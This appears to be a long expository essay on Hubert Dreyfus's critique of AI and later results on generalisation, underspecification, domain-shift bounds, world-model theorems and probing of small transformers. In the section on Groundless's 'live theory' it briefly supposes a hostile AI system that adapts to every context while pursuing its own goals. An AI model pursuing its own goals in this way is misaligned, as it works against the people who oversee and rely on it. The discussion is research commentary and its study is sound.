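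A programmer could have fixed the cholera case by adding one rule about replacing lost fluid. McCarthy thought the general remedy was similar, and that researchers had to find a way to state common-sense knowledge formally, though he admitted this had proved very difficult. Dreyfus thought this project rested on a mistake about knowledge.

### Dreyfus's four assumptions

In 1972, Dreyfus identified four assumptions that he thought kept AI researchers optimistic despite slow progress.

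- *Biological:* the brain processes information in discrete steps, with neurons or something like them acting as on/off switches.
- *Psychological:* the mind works on pieces of information by following formal rules, often unconsciously.
- *Epistemological:* formal rules can capture all knowledge, so a computer could use them to reproduce intelligent behaviour even if people don't follow them.
- *Ontological:* the world consists of separate facts, each of which holds independently of the others and of any situation.

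Dreyfus considered the biological assumption a question for brain research and thought the evidence was already against it. But he argued that even if neurons were switches, the brain might be a randomly connected network of them, with no rules about chess or medicine. He accepted that a digital computer could simulate such a network. He was therefore criticizing a way of programming computers, and his early arguments do not automatically apply to a neural network running on a computer.

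Dreyfus argued against the psychological assumption by pointing out that chess players report noticing areas of strength and weakness, not following rules. That objection does not affect the epistemological assumption, which is only that rules could reproduce what people do. Against this second assumption, he used examples of odd but intelligible language. In a conversation about promising authors, a listener can understand "The idea is in the pen", although a program with rules about which objects fit inside pens would reject it. A programmer could add a rule for this sentence, but speakers could then break the new rule and still make sense. Dreyfus conceded that this was not a proof, because people may be wrong to feel that they could go on breaking rules for ever.

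### The box in the pen

Dreyfus's main argument concerns relevance. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had imagined a story in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it, with the sentence "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that "pen" here means a playpen. Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, proposed giving programs enough facts about the sizes of things to rule out a fountain pen. Dreyfus replied that size rules out a fountain pen only in an ordinary setting. If a spy whispers the sentence in a James Bond film, the box may well be inside a fountain pen. A program would therefore have to recognise the situation before it could tell what the facts about size implied.

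1. The situation determines which facts are relevant and what they mean.
2. A rule-based program can recognise a situation only by its features, and there are indefinitely many of these, including the temperature, the day of the week and the number of insects in the room.
3. Only a wider situation determines which of those features are relevant. At a social gathering, clothes usually matter and insects do not.
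4. The program must therefore recognise the wider situation first, and so on without end, unless some features have the same relevance in every situation.
5. Nobody has found such features.

Dreyfus granted that a computer escapes Ryle's regress, because it just executes its instructions, but he thought this moved the difficulty to the data. A hole in a punched card triggers the same response whatever the situation, whereas the meaning of almost anything to a person depends on the situation. He suggested that people carry over expectations from the moment before, but a programmer still has to start the process somewhere. Dreyfus saw one possible way out, which was to give a machine a few reflexes like a baby's response to smiles and let it learn the rest. He said nobody in AI was attempting this, and he doubted that it would explain how fixed responses become flexible.

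The argument is strong against writing rules for relevance by hand. It is weaker as a limit on computers, because step 5 only records a failure so far, and step 2 does not cover a system that has learned how much weight to give each feature. Most current language models do something like this through a mechanism called attention. For each pair of words, the model computes a list of numbers from each word, multiplies the matching entries and adds the products. The lists (2, 1) and (3, 0) give 6, while (2, 1) and (0, 3) give 3. A higher total lets one word affect the other more. After training, "box" can affect how the model processes "pen", although nobody has written a rule about the sizes of boxes.

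*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), which continues Dreyfus's criticism, accepts that attention can pick out relevant features without an infinite regress of rules. It objects that the model calculates relevance as closeness between lists of numbers and does not care about anything. Even if that is true, a system that cares about nothing could still interpret "pen" correctly. A more practical worry is that weights learned from familiar sentences may pick out the wrong features in unfamiliar ones.

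### A world already divided into objects

Dreyfus illustrated the ontological assumption with McCarthy's attempt to treat "being at home" as a fact about a physical state. A man can be at home while in the back yard, and he can stand inside a house he owns without being at home if he has not moved his furniture in yet. Being at home depends on ownership, habit and purpose as well as on where he is.

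Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made a related criticism in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He argued that early AI researchers assumed the world was already divided into distinct objects with definite properties, which a program only had to represent and reason about. Smith considered dividing the world into objects a large part of intelligence. People pick out hills, debts and illnesses in ways that suit what they are doing, and they can change the division when it works badly. MYCIN's builders divided medicine into organisms, sites of infection and drugs in advance, and the program had no way to detect that this division left out what mattered most about cholera.

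Smith thought neural networks were an advance because they can start from masses of fine detail, such as the brightness of each point in an image. He still held that they only "reckon", his word for calculating without being answerable to the world the calculation is about. Even without accepting his account of judgement, one can test a system for this failing by giving it a case that its categories describe badly and checking whether it detects the mismatch. His criticism applies most clearly to a network that must label every picture "cat" or "dog", since it has only those two categories and the people who labelled its training data chose them.

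### From novice to expert

Dreyfus developed his own account of skill with his brother Stuart, who studied decision-making at the University of California, Berkeley. *A five-stage model of the mental activities involved in directed skill acquisition* (1980), their report for the US Air Force, named the stages novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. The brothers soon changed the list, and its best-known version runs from novice to expert. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (2021), by B. Scot Rousse and Stuart Dreyfus, restores mastery as a sixth stage for highly motivated performers.

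| Stage | How the person acts | A chess player at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Applies rules to features that are the same in every context | Counts the pieces and follows rules about controlling the centre |
| Advanced beginner | Also notices aspects that depend on the context | Sees a weakness on the king's side |
| Competent | Chooses a plan and attends to what bears on it | Decides to attack the king and looks for ways to do it |
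| Proficient | Sees at once what matters, then works out what to do | Grasps within seconds that the game turns on the king's side |
| Expert | Sees at once what to do | Finds that the right move comes to mind |

Instruction starts with rules. Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, explains that the teacher breaks the task into "context-free features" that a beginner can recognise. The controversial claim is that experts stop using rules altogether. Coeckelbergh (2018), in *Skillful coping with and through technologies*, calls this the strong view and contrasts it with a weak view, on which experts use both rules and implicit knowledge, depending on the situation. He reads Hubert Dreyfus as holding the strong view, which is also at issue in Dreyfus's dispute with McDowell.

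The strong view rests largely on how expert performance feels and how fast it is. Experts are rarely aware of following rules, and their performance becomes halting when they return to the ones they first learned. But people can follow rules without noticing, and the brothers admitted in 1992 that the hidden-rules account was "not provably mistaken". They also wrote that skilled people go back to reasoning from a theory in entirely novel situations. This fits the weak view better. It suggests that intuition works for experts in cases that resemble past ones, and that an artificial system with only intuition would have nothing to fall back on in other cases.

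### What Dreyfus said about chess

In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Dreyfus wrote that one particular chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Later retellings turned this remark about a single game into the popular story that Dreyfus said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess and then lost to a computer himself. He did lose to a program called MacHack at MIT in 1967, but *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) shows that he never made the prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a milder version of the mistake in a 2017 radio interview, when he said Dreyfus believed computers would never play good chess.

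In his 1965 report, Dreyfus wrote that a computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, and he recognised that chess is such a problem. He reminded television viewers of this in 1997, the day after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He did not mention that a table in the same report lists chess among the "uncomputable games", by which he meant that no computer could master it in practice.

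Martin and Williams reconstruct his reasoning as an argument by elimination. Chess has too many possible continuations for a computer to play perfectly by working through them all. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games, and a machine that examined a million of them a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years.

Some games have a simple rule for choosing winning moves, though nobody knows of one for chess. In nim, two players take turns to remove matches from rows, as many as they like from one row at a time, and whoever takes the last match wins. If the row sizes are written in binary, one above another, a player who always leaves an even number of ones in every column will win. Rows of 3, 4 and 5 matches are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. The middle column has a single one, so the winning move is to take two matches from the row of three. That leaves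 001, 100 and 101, with an even number of ones in every column. A computer at the 1951 Festival of Britain used this rule to play nim without looking ahead.

The remaining option was to search only the promising moves, which human players recognise at a glance. Programmers tried to capture this ability in heuristics, such as not giving up a queen for a pawn, but these hold only when other things are equal. Dreyfus thought experts know when to break them but could never state that knowledge as further rules, so he expected the approach to fail.

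Deep Blue searched selectively, but it also stored 700,000 games by grandmasters. When a position matched one in the store, the program checked which moves players had made from there, how often, how strong those players were and how the games ended. It gave successful moves a bonus, and sometimes it played a well-tried move without searching. Martin and Williams argue that Dreyfus had overlooked this option. The look-up procedure was explicit, but the moves came from people who might have been unable to explain them. The programmers had used the players' know-how without anyone stating it as a rule. Martin and Williams suggest that the stored games resemble ChatGPT's training text in this respect.

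Stored games help only when a position has occurred before, and in other positions Deep Blue had to rely on search. Martin and Williams do not measure how much the stored games contributed to its victory. If Deep Blue won mainly through search, Dreyfus made the simpler mistake of underestimating an approach he had considered and dismissed. The comparison with ChatGPT is also loose, because a language model learns weights from its text and can respond to sentences that nobody has written before. Still, Deep Blue's win does not refute Dreyfus's account of human players, since it shows only that a machine can play as well by other means.

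### Networks and the meaning of "the same type"

By the early 1990s, many researchers had turned from written rules to neural networks. Although the designer of a network still decides how to represent the inputs and outputs and which examples to use, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, welcomed the fact that the designer need not supply a theory of the subject. They took this as evidence that intelligent behaviour does not have to come from applying a theory, and saw no obvious reason why networks could not succeed at chess.

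Their objection concerns generalisation. A useful network must respond to a new input as it did to earlier inputs of the same type, but what counts as the same type depends on the learner's inductive bias. Most people share a sense of which ways to continue a series of numbers are simple and reasonable, but a network's bias may differ. When the network gives an unexpected answer, an observer can say that it failed to generalise, but could equally say that it had been using a different definition of the type all along, which the new case exposed.

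Dreyfus and Dreyfus illustrate the point with what they call a legend. In the early days of the perceptron, a simple neural network of the late 1950s, the army is supposed to have trained a network to detect tanks among trees, using photographs of the same wood with and without tanks. The network correctly sorted other photographs from both sets that the researchers had held back, but it failed completely on new pictures taken in the same wood. Someone eventually noticed that the original photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

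The story includes no researchers' names or data, so it isn't evidence that any network ever failed in this way. It does show how a shortcut could escape detection. The held-out photographs had the same link between tanks and sunshine as the training photographs, so testing on them could not reveal the problem.

The brothers conclude that a network must share the brain's size, architecture, initial connections and socialisation to share people's sense of how to generalise. That goes well beyond what the tank story supports. Photographing the wood with and without tanks in both kinds of weather would have removed this shortcut, but the harder problem is that researchers can remove only the shortcuts they think of.

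The paper's other main argument is that a network has so many adjustable connections that even tens of thousands of correct answers do not determine them all. Two networks that start from different settings might learn every training case perfectly and then respond quite differently to new cases. The brothers argue that there would then be little reason to trust either one. Researchers have since measured this effect, which they call underspecification.

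Dreyfus and Dreyfus add that the success stories of the time came from training many networks and publicising the one that did best on additional test cases. A network chosen this way may have done well by chance. If a hundred networks guessed the answers to ten yes-or-no cases, the chance that at least one would get nine or more right is about two in three.

Human experts also learn from different cases in different orders, yet they tend to agree. The psychologist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had suggested that they remember tens of thousands of cases and act on the most similar ones, but this doesn't explain which measure of similarity they use. The brothers thought that experts agree because they begin by learning much the same theory, which gives their brains similar starting points. Later experience modifies the connections without making them diverge too far. The brothers proposed that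 networks should also learn concepts first and then learn from large numbers of cases, but admitted that nobody knew how to build such a network.

Later work shows that strong play does not require this order. In 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules of chess and became stronger than any human by playing against itself. It combined a neural network with a search of possible moves. But the brothers' proposal was aimed at generalising as people do, which is a different achievement from winning games.

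### What later writers keep

The objection about similarity has held up better than the one about relevance, because it applies to learning itself. Other writers still make Dreyfus's broader claim that understanding requires living in a world where things matter. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) attributes models' fluent false statements to their lack of such a life. But models also lack it when they make true statements, so one cannot predict from this lack alone which answers will be wrong. People can make such predictions from the Dreyfuses' objection about similarity if they know which shortcuts the training data allow.

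Explicit rules and symbols also have defenders, and the game of nim illustrates their advantage. Mathematicians have proved that the binary rule for nim works for any number of rows of any length. A network's perfect score on a limited set of games would not prove that it can play all the others correctly.

Schuering and Schmid (2024), in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, consider hybrid systems, which join learned models to explicit rules or stored facts in the hope that each will make up for the other's faults. They support hybrids with reservations, warning that the weaknesses might combine instead of the strengths. They think hybrids have come closer to refuting Dreyfus on common sense but have not done so. A car programmed to hit a pole rather than a person, they argue, does the right thing only because somebody wrote the rule.

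Schuering and Schmid's best example of common sense is a voice assistant that uses live data for the user's location to answer a question about traffic. This is weak evidence, because the designers had already decided that location was relevant, and Dreyfus said that rules could not make that decision in general. Schuering and Schmid also suggest that people cannot build creative machines because they cannot put into words how creativity works. Deep Blue is evidence against this, because its programmers used recorded games without needing the grandmasters to explain their moves.

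### Live theory

Sahil, an AI safety researcher, and his collaborators in the group Groundless also object to fixed formal structures, but they see learned models as part of the remedy. Groundless' *Diffuse Concepts* explains that people usually carry an insight from one setting to another by stating what the settings have in common, often as an equation with variables, and then filling in the local details. Whatever does not fit the variables is lost. An email template that begins "Dear {FirstName}" is one example. The group proposes instead describing the email's purpose and having a language model write a different message for each recipient.

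"Live theory" extends this idea from emails to theories. Groundless holds, for example, that nobody can give a single formal definition of deception that suits every AI system. Researchers would instead write an informal "theory-prompt". An AI system would combine it with a detailed description of one setting to produce an account of deception for that setting, so the shared theory would have no fixed core.

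Sympathetic readers have asked what the proposal's key terms mean, especially "sensitivity". Sahil answered that being sensitive to something means responding with care to what is meaningful about it, and that the term may have no single formal definition. One reader suggested using a separate word, such as "adaptability", for responsiveness without care, because a hostile AI system could adapt very well to every context while pursuing its own goals.

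Declining to define the terms is consistent with the proposal, but it makes the proposal hard to test. If two models turned the same theory-prompt into conflicting accounts of deception, researchers would normally use a fixed definition to decide between them, but the proposal provides none. The email example also assumes that the language model adjusts properly to each guest. A model that had learned only a pattern for cheerful invitations might urge a recent widow to bring her husband, even if its input mentioned his death.

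## Mathematical results on behaviour outside the training data

The Dreyfus brothers argued that a network's answers to new cases depend on its inductive bias as well as its training examples. Mathematical results support this by showing that success on training cases guarantees nothing about other cases without an assumption about how the two are related. A theorem from 2025 instead assumes that an agent already succeeds at many tasks, and shows what information the agent's behaviour must contain about its environment.

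### No free lunch

Suppose three yes-or-no features describe every case, giving eight possible cases, each with a correct label of yes or no. A learner has seen the labels of six. The labels of the other two could be yes and yes, yes and no, no and yes, or no and no. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets both right in one of these four possibilities, only one right in two of them, and neither right in the remaining one. Averaged over the four possibilities, it is right half the time, so a learner that looks for the simplest pattern does no better than one that tosses a coin.

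This is a small instance of the no-free-lunch theorem. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the general form, which is that all algorithms have the same average score if every possible problem of a given type counts equally. Giving every labelling equal weight amounts to assuming that the cases a learner has seen carry no information about the rest. The common claim that the theorem proves no general-purpose learning method can exist depends on this assumption. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption absurd for any real situation. It connects the opposite assumption to what David Hume called the uniformity of nature, which he thought people rely on without a valid argument.

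One measure of how much structure data have is their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints them. A very short program can print a million alternating ones and zeros. But there are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Almost all the labellings in a uniform average are therefore noise.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about come from the small share of problems that have structure, and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit them. The 2011 paper on Occam's razor proves that some learners beat others if simpler problems get more weight in the average. However, its best learners are idealized, and a computer could only approach their answers over unlimited time.

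The theorem thus allows a great deal of learning in a structured world. But a preference for simplicity does not help a learner choose between two equally simple rules that fit the training data equally well.

### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how far a system's error can rise when it moves from one setting to another. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the email of existing users, the source domain S, which a new user then applies to her own email, the target domain T. Let H be the set of rules the learner can choose from and h the rule it chose. Apart from a term for the limited size of the samples, the bound is

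error of h on T ≤ error of h on S + ½d + λ

- *Source error* is the share of the existing users' email that h misclassifies.
- *Divergence*, d, measures how differently the rules in H can behave in the two domains. Any two rules disagree on some share of S and some share of T, and ½d is the largest gap between those shares for any pair.
- *Joint error*, λ, belongs to the one rule in H with the lowest total error on the two domains, and equals that total. It is large if the users' ideas of spam differ so much that no rule in H suits them all.

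The proof compares h with h\*, the rule with the lowest total error on S and T. On T, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on T at most ½d more often than on S, and on S they disagree only where one of them is wrong. So the error of h on T is at most the error of h on S, plus ½d, plus the errors of h\* on both domains, which add up to λ. With a source error of 3 per cent, ½d of 10 per cent and λ of 4 per cent, the filter would misclassify at most 17 per cent of the new user's email.

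For large models the bound rarely gives a useful number. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) points out that λ can't be estimated directly without correct labels from the target domain, which are missing in this setting. Computing d requires searching all pairs of rules in H, which is infeasible for a neural network, and an incomplete search can underestimate d, so the result is not a guarantee.

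The sample term is also a problem because it grows with the VC dimension of H, the largest number of cases that the rules in H can label in every possible way. If that number is v and there are m unlabelled examples from each domain, the term is roughly 4√(2v ln(2m) / m). For a VC dimension of one million, it falls below 100 per cent only when m reaches about 670 million. The VC dimension of common kinds of network is at least on the order of their number of weights, and large language models have billions of weights.

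Even with unlimited data, the divergence can make the bound useless. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, show that ½d reaches its maximum of 100 per cent if two rules in H agree on all of S and disagree on all of T. Such a pair is easy to find if the rules can tell the two domains apart, as a network can tell photographs from drawings. ½d can then be 100 per cent even if the network classifies the drawings perfectly.

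Newer bounds have had similar problems. Breitholtz and Johansson list 25, none of which the original papers had computed in full. They adapted four to neural networks and computed them for handwritten digits and chest X-rays. The tests were designed to be favourable, in that the rule linking images to labels stayed the same and every kind of image in the target domain also occurred in the source. All four bounds still allowed an error above 100 per cent. Using part of the training data to set up the calculation made some of them informative, but the guarantee then covered the average of many slightly different networks, not the single network that a hospital might install.

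Rosenfeld and Garg state that no one can bound error under distribution shift without assumptions, and they try to make theirs plausible. They train a "critic", a simple rule that agrees with the model on the old data and disagrees with it as much as possible on unlabelled new data. They assume that the shift to the new data increases the model's disagreement with the true labels by no more than it increases its disagreement with the critic. If even the critic disagrees little with the model on the new data, the model's error there should be low.

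The most cautious version of this bound held on all 11 image datasets tested, while four earlier methods underestimated the error in most cases. However, it overstated the error by 28 percentage points on average for models trained in the usual ways. Its success is evidence that the true labelling rules in these datasets were fairly simple, but it does not prove that the rule in a new dataset will be simple too.

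### Two cues that always agree

Suppose a network has to tell apples from pears in photographs taken at one farm. A machine there sorts the fruit by shape, putting round fruit in red crates and the rest in green ones. One fruit in twenty has a misleading shape. Every photograph shows both the fruit and its crate. Shape and crate colour always agree, so a predictor that uses either one is right 95 per cent of the time.

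At a second farm, the pickers use whichever crate is nearest. The predictor that uses shape is still right 95 per cent of the time, but the accuracy of the one that uses crate colour falls to 50 per cent. A network could also use both cues. If it follows crate colour in a fraction *q* of the cases where the cues conflict, its accuracy at the second farm is 95 − 45*q* per cent. At the first farm the cues never conflict, so all these predictors give the same answer to every photograph, and testing there cannot distinguish them.

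The bound of Ben-David and colleagues cannot distinguish the shape rule from the crate rule either. In this example, H contains only these two rules, each with a source error of 5 per cent. They always agree at the first farm but disagree half the time at the second, so ½d is 50 per cent. The shape rule has the lowest joint error, 5 + 5 = 10 per cent. The bound is therefore 65 per cent for both rules, although their true errors at the second farm are 5 and 50 per cent. The bound is correct, but it is the same for both because it has to cover every rule in H.

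D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The Dreyfus brothers had described the same problem in 1992. Underspecification differs from cases in which the training data favour a shortcut. For example, surgeons draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous, and those marks may reflect information that the photograph does not contain. A network that ignored the ink would then score worse in training. At the first farm, by contrast, a network could use shape without scoring worse, but nothing in the data makes it do so.

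### Retraining the same model

Underspecification can affect even a model whose equations are correct. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic in which each infected person infects others at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. In the early weeks almost everyone is still susceptible, so cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and the data determine only this difference. Values of β = 0.3 and D = 10 give 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. The two forecasts are practically identical early on, but about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first and only about 4.5 per cent in the second. More early case counts would barely help to distinguish them, but a separate study of how long patients stay infectious would.

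For neural networks, the team trained the same model repeatedly on the same data, changing only arbitrary details, usually the random numbers that set some of the starting weights. They checked that the copies did about equally well on an ordinary test, then gave them a stress test of inputs chosen to expose differences. They also tried a linear model that predicts eye pressure from genes, varying which of several closely correlated genetic variants it used.

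| Model | Versions | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an image classifier | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated pictures: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| BiT, a larger image classifier | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Very low contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| BERT, a language model, rating how similar two sentences are | 100 | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation of its gender associations for jobs with the real share of women in them: 0.3 to 0.7 |
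| Genetic score for eye pressure | 1,000 | Similar errors on British patients | Widely varying errors on other patients |

A version's score on the ordinary test was a poor guide to its score on the stress test. For the genetic scores, the rank correlation between the two was 0.135. Ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data. Ten copies of a skin-disease classifier varied unusually on one skin type, though that analysis was exploratory and chance may explain the result.

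These experiments showed that arbitrary choices in training could affect how a model behaved on unfamiliar inputs, but not that such choices caused most of the failures. Pixelation lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies by 56 percentage points on average, far more than the differences between them, so most of the loss must have come from something they shared. Changing the starting weights produces only some of the solutions that fit the data, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledged, so the problem is probably larger than the experiments showed. The models date from 2020 or earlier, and the figures are weak evidence of how much current models vary.

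### Agents that can reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent succeeds at a wide range of goals, an observer can recover an accurate predictive model of its environment from its choices. The proof assumes that the agent succeeds. Like the other results in this section, it does not predict that a trained system will succeed in new conditions.

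The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, with probabilities that never change, and every state can eventually be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the true state and chooses its actions without randomness.

A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent must also meet a *regret bound*, which limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible agent's. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent.

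The proof uses the agent's choices as a measurement. Suppose a door opens on 30 per cent of a robot's pushes, and an experimenter wants to find this figure.

1. The experimenter gives the robot an either-or goal. It may step left first and then have the door open *at most* k times in ten pushes, or step right first and then have it open *more than* k times.
2. The first step commits the robot to one alternative, so a good agent takes the step that leads to the likelier one.
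3. The experimenter repeats the question with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The chance of at most k openings is 3 per cent for k = 0, then 15, 38 and 65 per cent. A perfect agent therefore steps right for the first three questions and left from k = 3 onwards.
4. The switch comes at the median number of openings, which is 3, and 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 30 per cent.
5. The experimenter does the same for every combination of state, action and next state. The resulting table of probabilities is enough to simulate the environment.

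A robot with δ = 0.1 would have to switch at the same point, whereas one with δ = 0.4 could also switch at k = 2. Ten pushes give only a rough estimate, since any true chance between about 26 and 36 per cent puts the median at 3. Longer goals narrow the range. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 7 percentage points at depth 101 (50 pushes) and about 0.7 points at depth 10,001. Even an agent that fails often reveals an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

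The regret bound is strict, because an agent that always fails at even one goal violates it. Richens and colleagues therefore also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the recovered probabilities were accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover the probabilities, at least in a very small environment.

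### Chance and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The first extension allows agents to choose partly at random, provided δ is below 0.5. An agent with δ = 0.5 could toss a coin at every either-or question and still meet the regret bound, so an experimenter would learn nothing from its choices. When δ is lower, the agent has to favour the more likely alternative whenever the odds are uneven enough, and the experimenter can look for the point where its preference changes.

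Cifuentes also shows that simpler questions are enough if the agent's choices are deterministic. In the original proof, "exactly three openings in ten pushes" covers 120 sequences. In his version, the agent chooses between only two sequences at a time, such as one opening or several failures in a row. If the chance of opening is 30 per cent, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row (34 per cent) to one opening, but prefers one opening to four failures in a row (24 per cent). These two choices alone show that the chance of opening is between about 27.5 and 32 per cent.

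The second extension covers agents that cannot fully observe the state, even those to which every state looks the same. Such an agent never knows where it is, but the goals in the proof have no time limit, so it can wander at random until it happens to reach the door and push it the required number of times. It needs skill only at the first step, when it chooses which outcome to bet on. As Cifuentes notes, it can even achieve a goal without knowing that it has. The result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true states, and it might fail if slow success counted for less.

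This also makes the original theorem less surprising. The goals in the proof are in effect bets on how often something happens, and anyone who bets well reveals that frequency through their bets.

### Does know-how imply factual knowledge?

The theorem shows that broad competence requires accurate information about the world. Even if that information counted as factual knowledge, it would follow only that this kind of know-how requires factual knowledge. Intellectualism makes the stronger claim that know-how consists in factual knowledge. An agent with a perfect table of probabilities still has to use the table to choose its actions. Ryle made the same point about a player who has memorised every maxim but cannot apply them.

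The theorem also does not show that the agent has such a table. An observer who knows the distance and the bullet's speed might calculate the wind speed from where Ryle's marksman aims. His aim contains that information, but he may have no opinion about the wind speed and no use for the figure in any other task. Richens and colleagues state this limit explicitly. They prove that the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, encodes a model, but they do not claim that the agent plans with the model, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

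The experimenter can estimate the door's chance of opening from ten pushes using only the robot's first step for each k from 0 to 10. The experimenter could get the same estimate from a printed card reading "right, right, right, then left". Nobody could use this template to plan a route, though its author must have had some information about the door.

A larger table that listed the right move for every goal in every situation would meet all the theorem's conditions. But the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so the table would be impossibly large. A real agent that handled every goal would need a more compact method, and an internal world model is an obvious candidate. This inference rests on limited memory rather than on the theorem. To find out whether a system uses such a model, researchers have to alter its internal states and see whether its choices change to match,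 as some have tried with small networks trained on games.

The theorem also does not imply that narrow agents need a model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is concerned only with the next step, its choices need not reveal any of the probabilities. For example, if pushing a door is more likely to open it than knocking, the agent can push every time without any information about how much more likely pushing is to work.

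Even agents with long goals may lack information about rare events. For an event that follows an action once in 1,000 tries, the error allowed at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is nearly five times the event's probability. The recovered model could therefore omit the event, even though that event may matter most in use.

The theorem assumes fixed probabilities, so it covers new goals in the same environment but not environments that change. Richens and colleagues contrast it with an earlier result by Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model. Learning a causal model requires more information than planning in a fixed environment. For example, knowing that two things always occur together may be enough for an agent to plan, even if it has no information about which causes the other.

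At the first farm, the fruit's shape determines the colour of its crate. An agent with a model of how the sorting machine works could predict that crate colour will be useless wherever there is no machine. An agent that had learned only how often shapes and colours occur together could reach every goal at the first farm but would have no basis for that prediction.

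## Small models trained on worlds with known rules

Researchers often train small models on data from a simple world, such as a board game or a simulated solar system. They choose the rules of that world and generate the training set, so they know the right answer to every question and whether a test case is new. They can also compare a model's internal activity with the true state of the world, and retrain the model with one thing changed to find the cause of a failure. In two well-known cases, one group concluded that a model had not learned the structure of its world, and another group later found a good deal of structure in the same or a similar model.

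### Boards and street maps

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and turning over any opposing discs they trap. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves. It learned to predict legal moves without being given the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a *probe*, a small separate predictor, to identify which disc, if any, was on each square from the network's internal activity. The probe recovered the board, and further tests linked this information to the moves the network predicted. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player about to move. Researchers could edit this internal board by adding and subtracting lists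 of numbers, and so control the predicted moves.

Legal moves alone are weak evidence that a network keeps track of a board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

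Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. They trained one network on the turns in the shortest routes between pairs of places. For new pairs, 99 per cent of its routes were valid and 97 per cent were the shortest possible, and a probe recovered the taxi's current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. Only 66 per cent of routes were valid when they replaced 1 per cent of turns, and 6 per cent when they replaced 10 per cent. The training routes had about 38 turns on average, and at the 1 per cent rate, 32 per cent of routes that long (1 − 0.99³⁸) would contain at least one forced turn. That is close to the 34 per cent that failed, so a single detour seems to have been enough to make the network fail.

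A network trained on random walks through the city did far better. More than 90 per cent of its routes were valid even when the researchers overrode half its turns. But the map they reconstructed from its routes had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over one another, and they concluded that this network's map was incoherent too.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. At 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the network's activity at least nine times out of ten. When they replaced the internal pattern for one intersection with the pattern for another, the network usually chose the turn that was right from the new position. Its errors arose because the patterns for thousands of intersections overlap. On long rides that were still far from their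 destination, which the training data almost never included, the network lost track of the taxi's position and chose turns that were legal somewhere else. Strengthening the pattern for the true position raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

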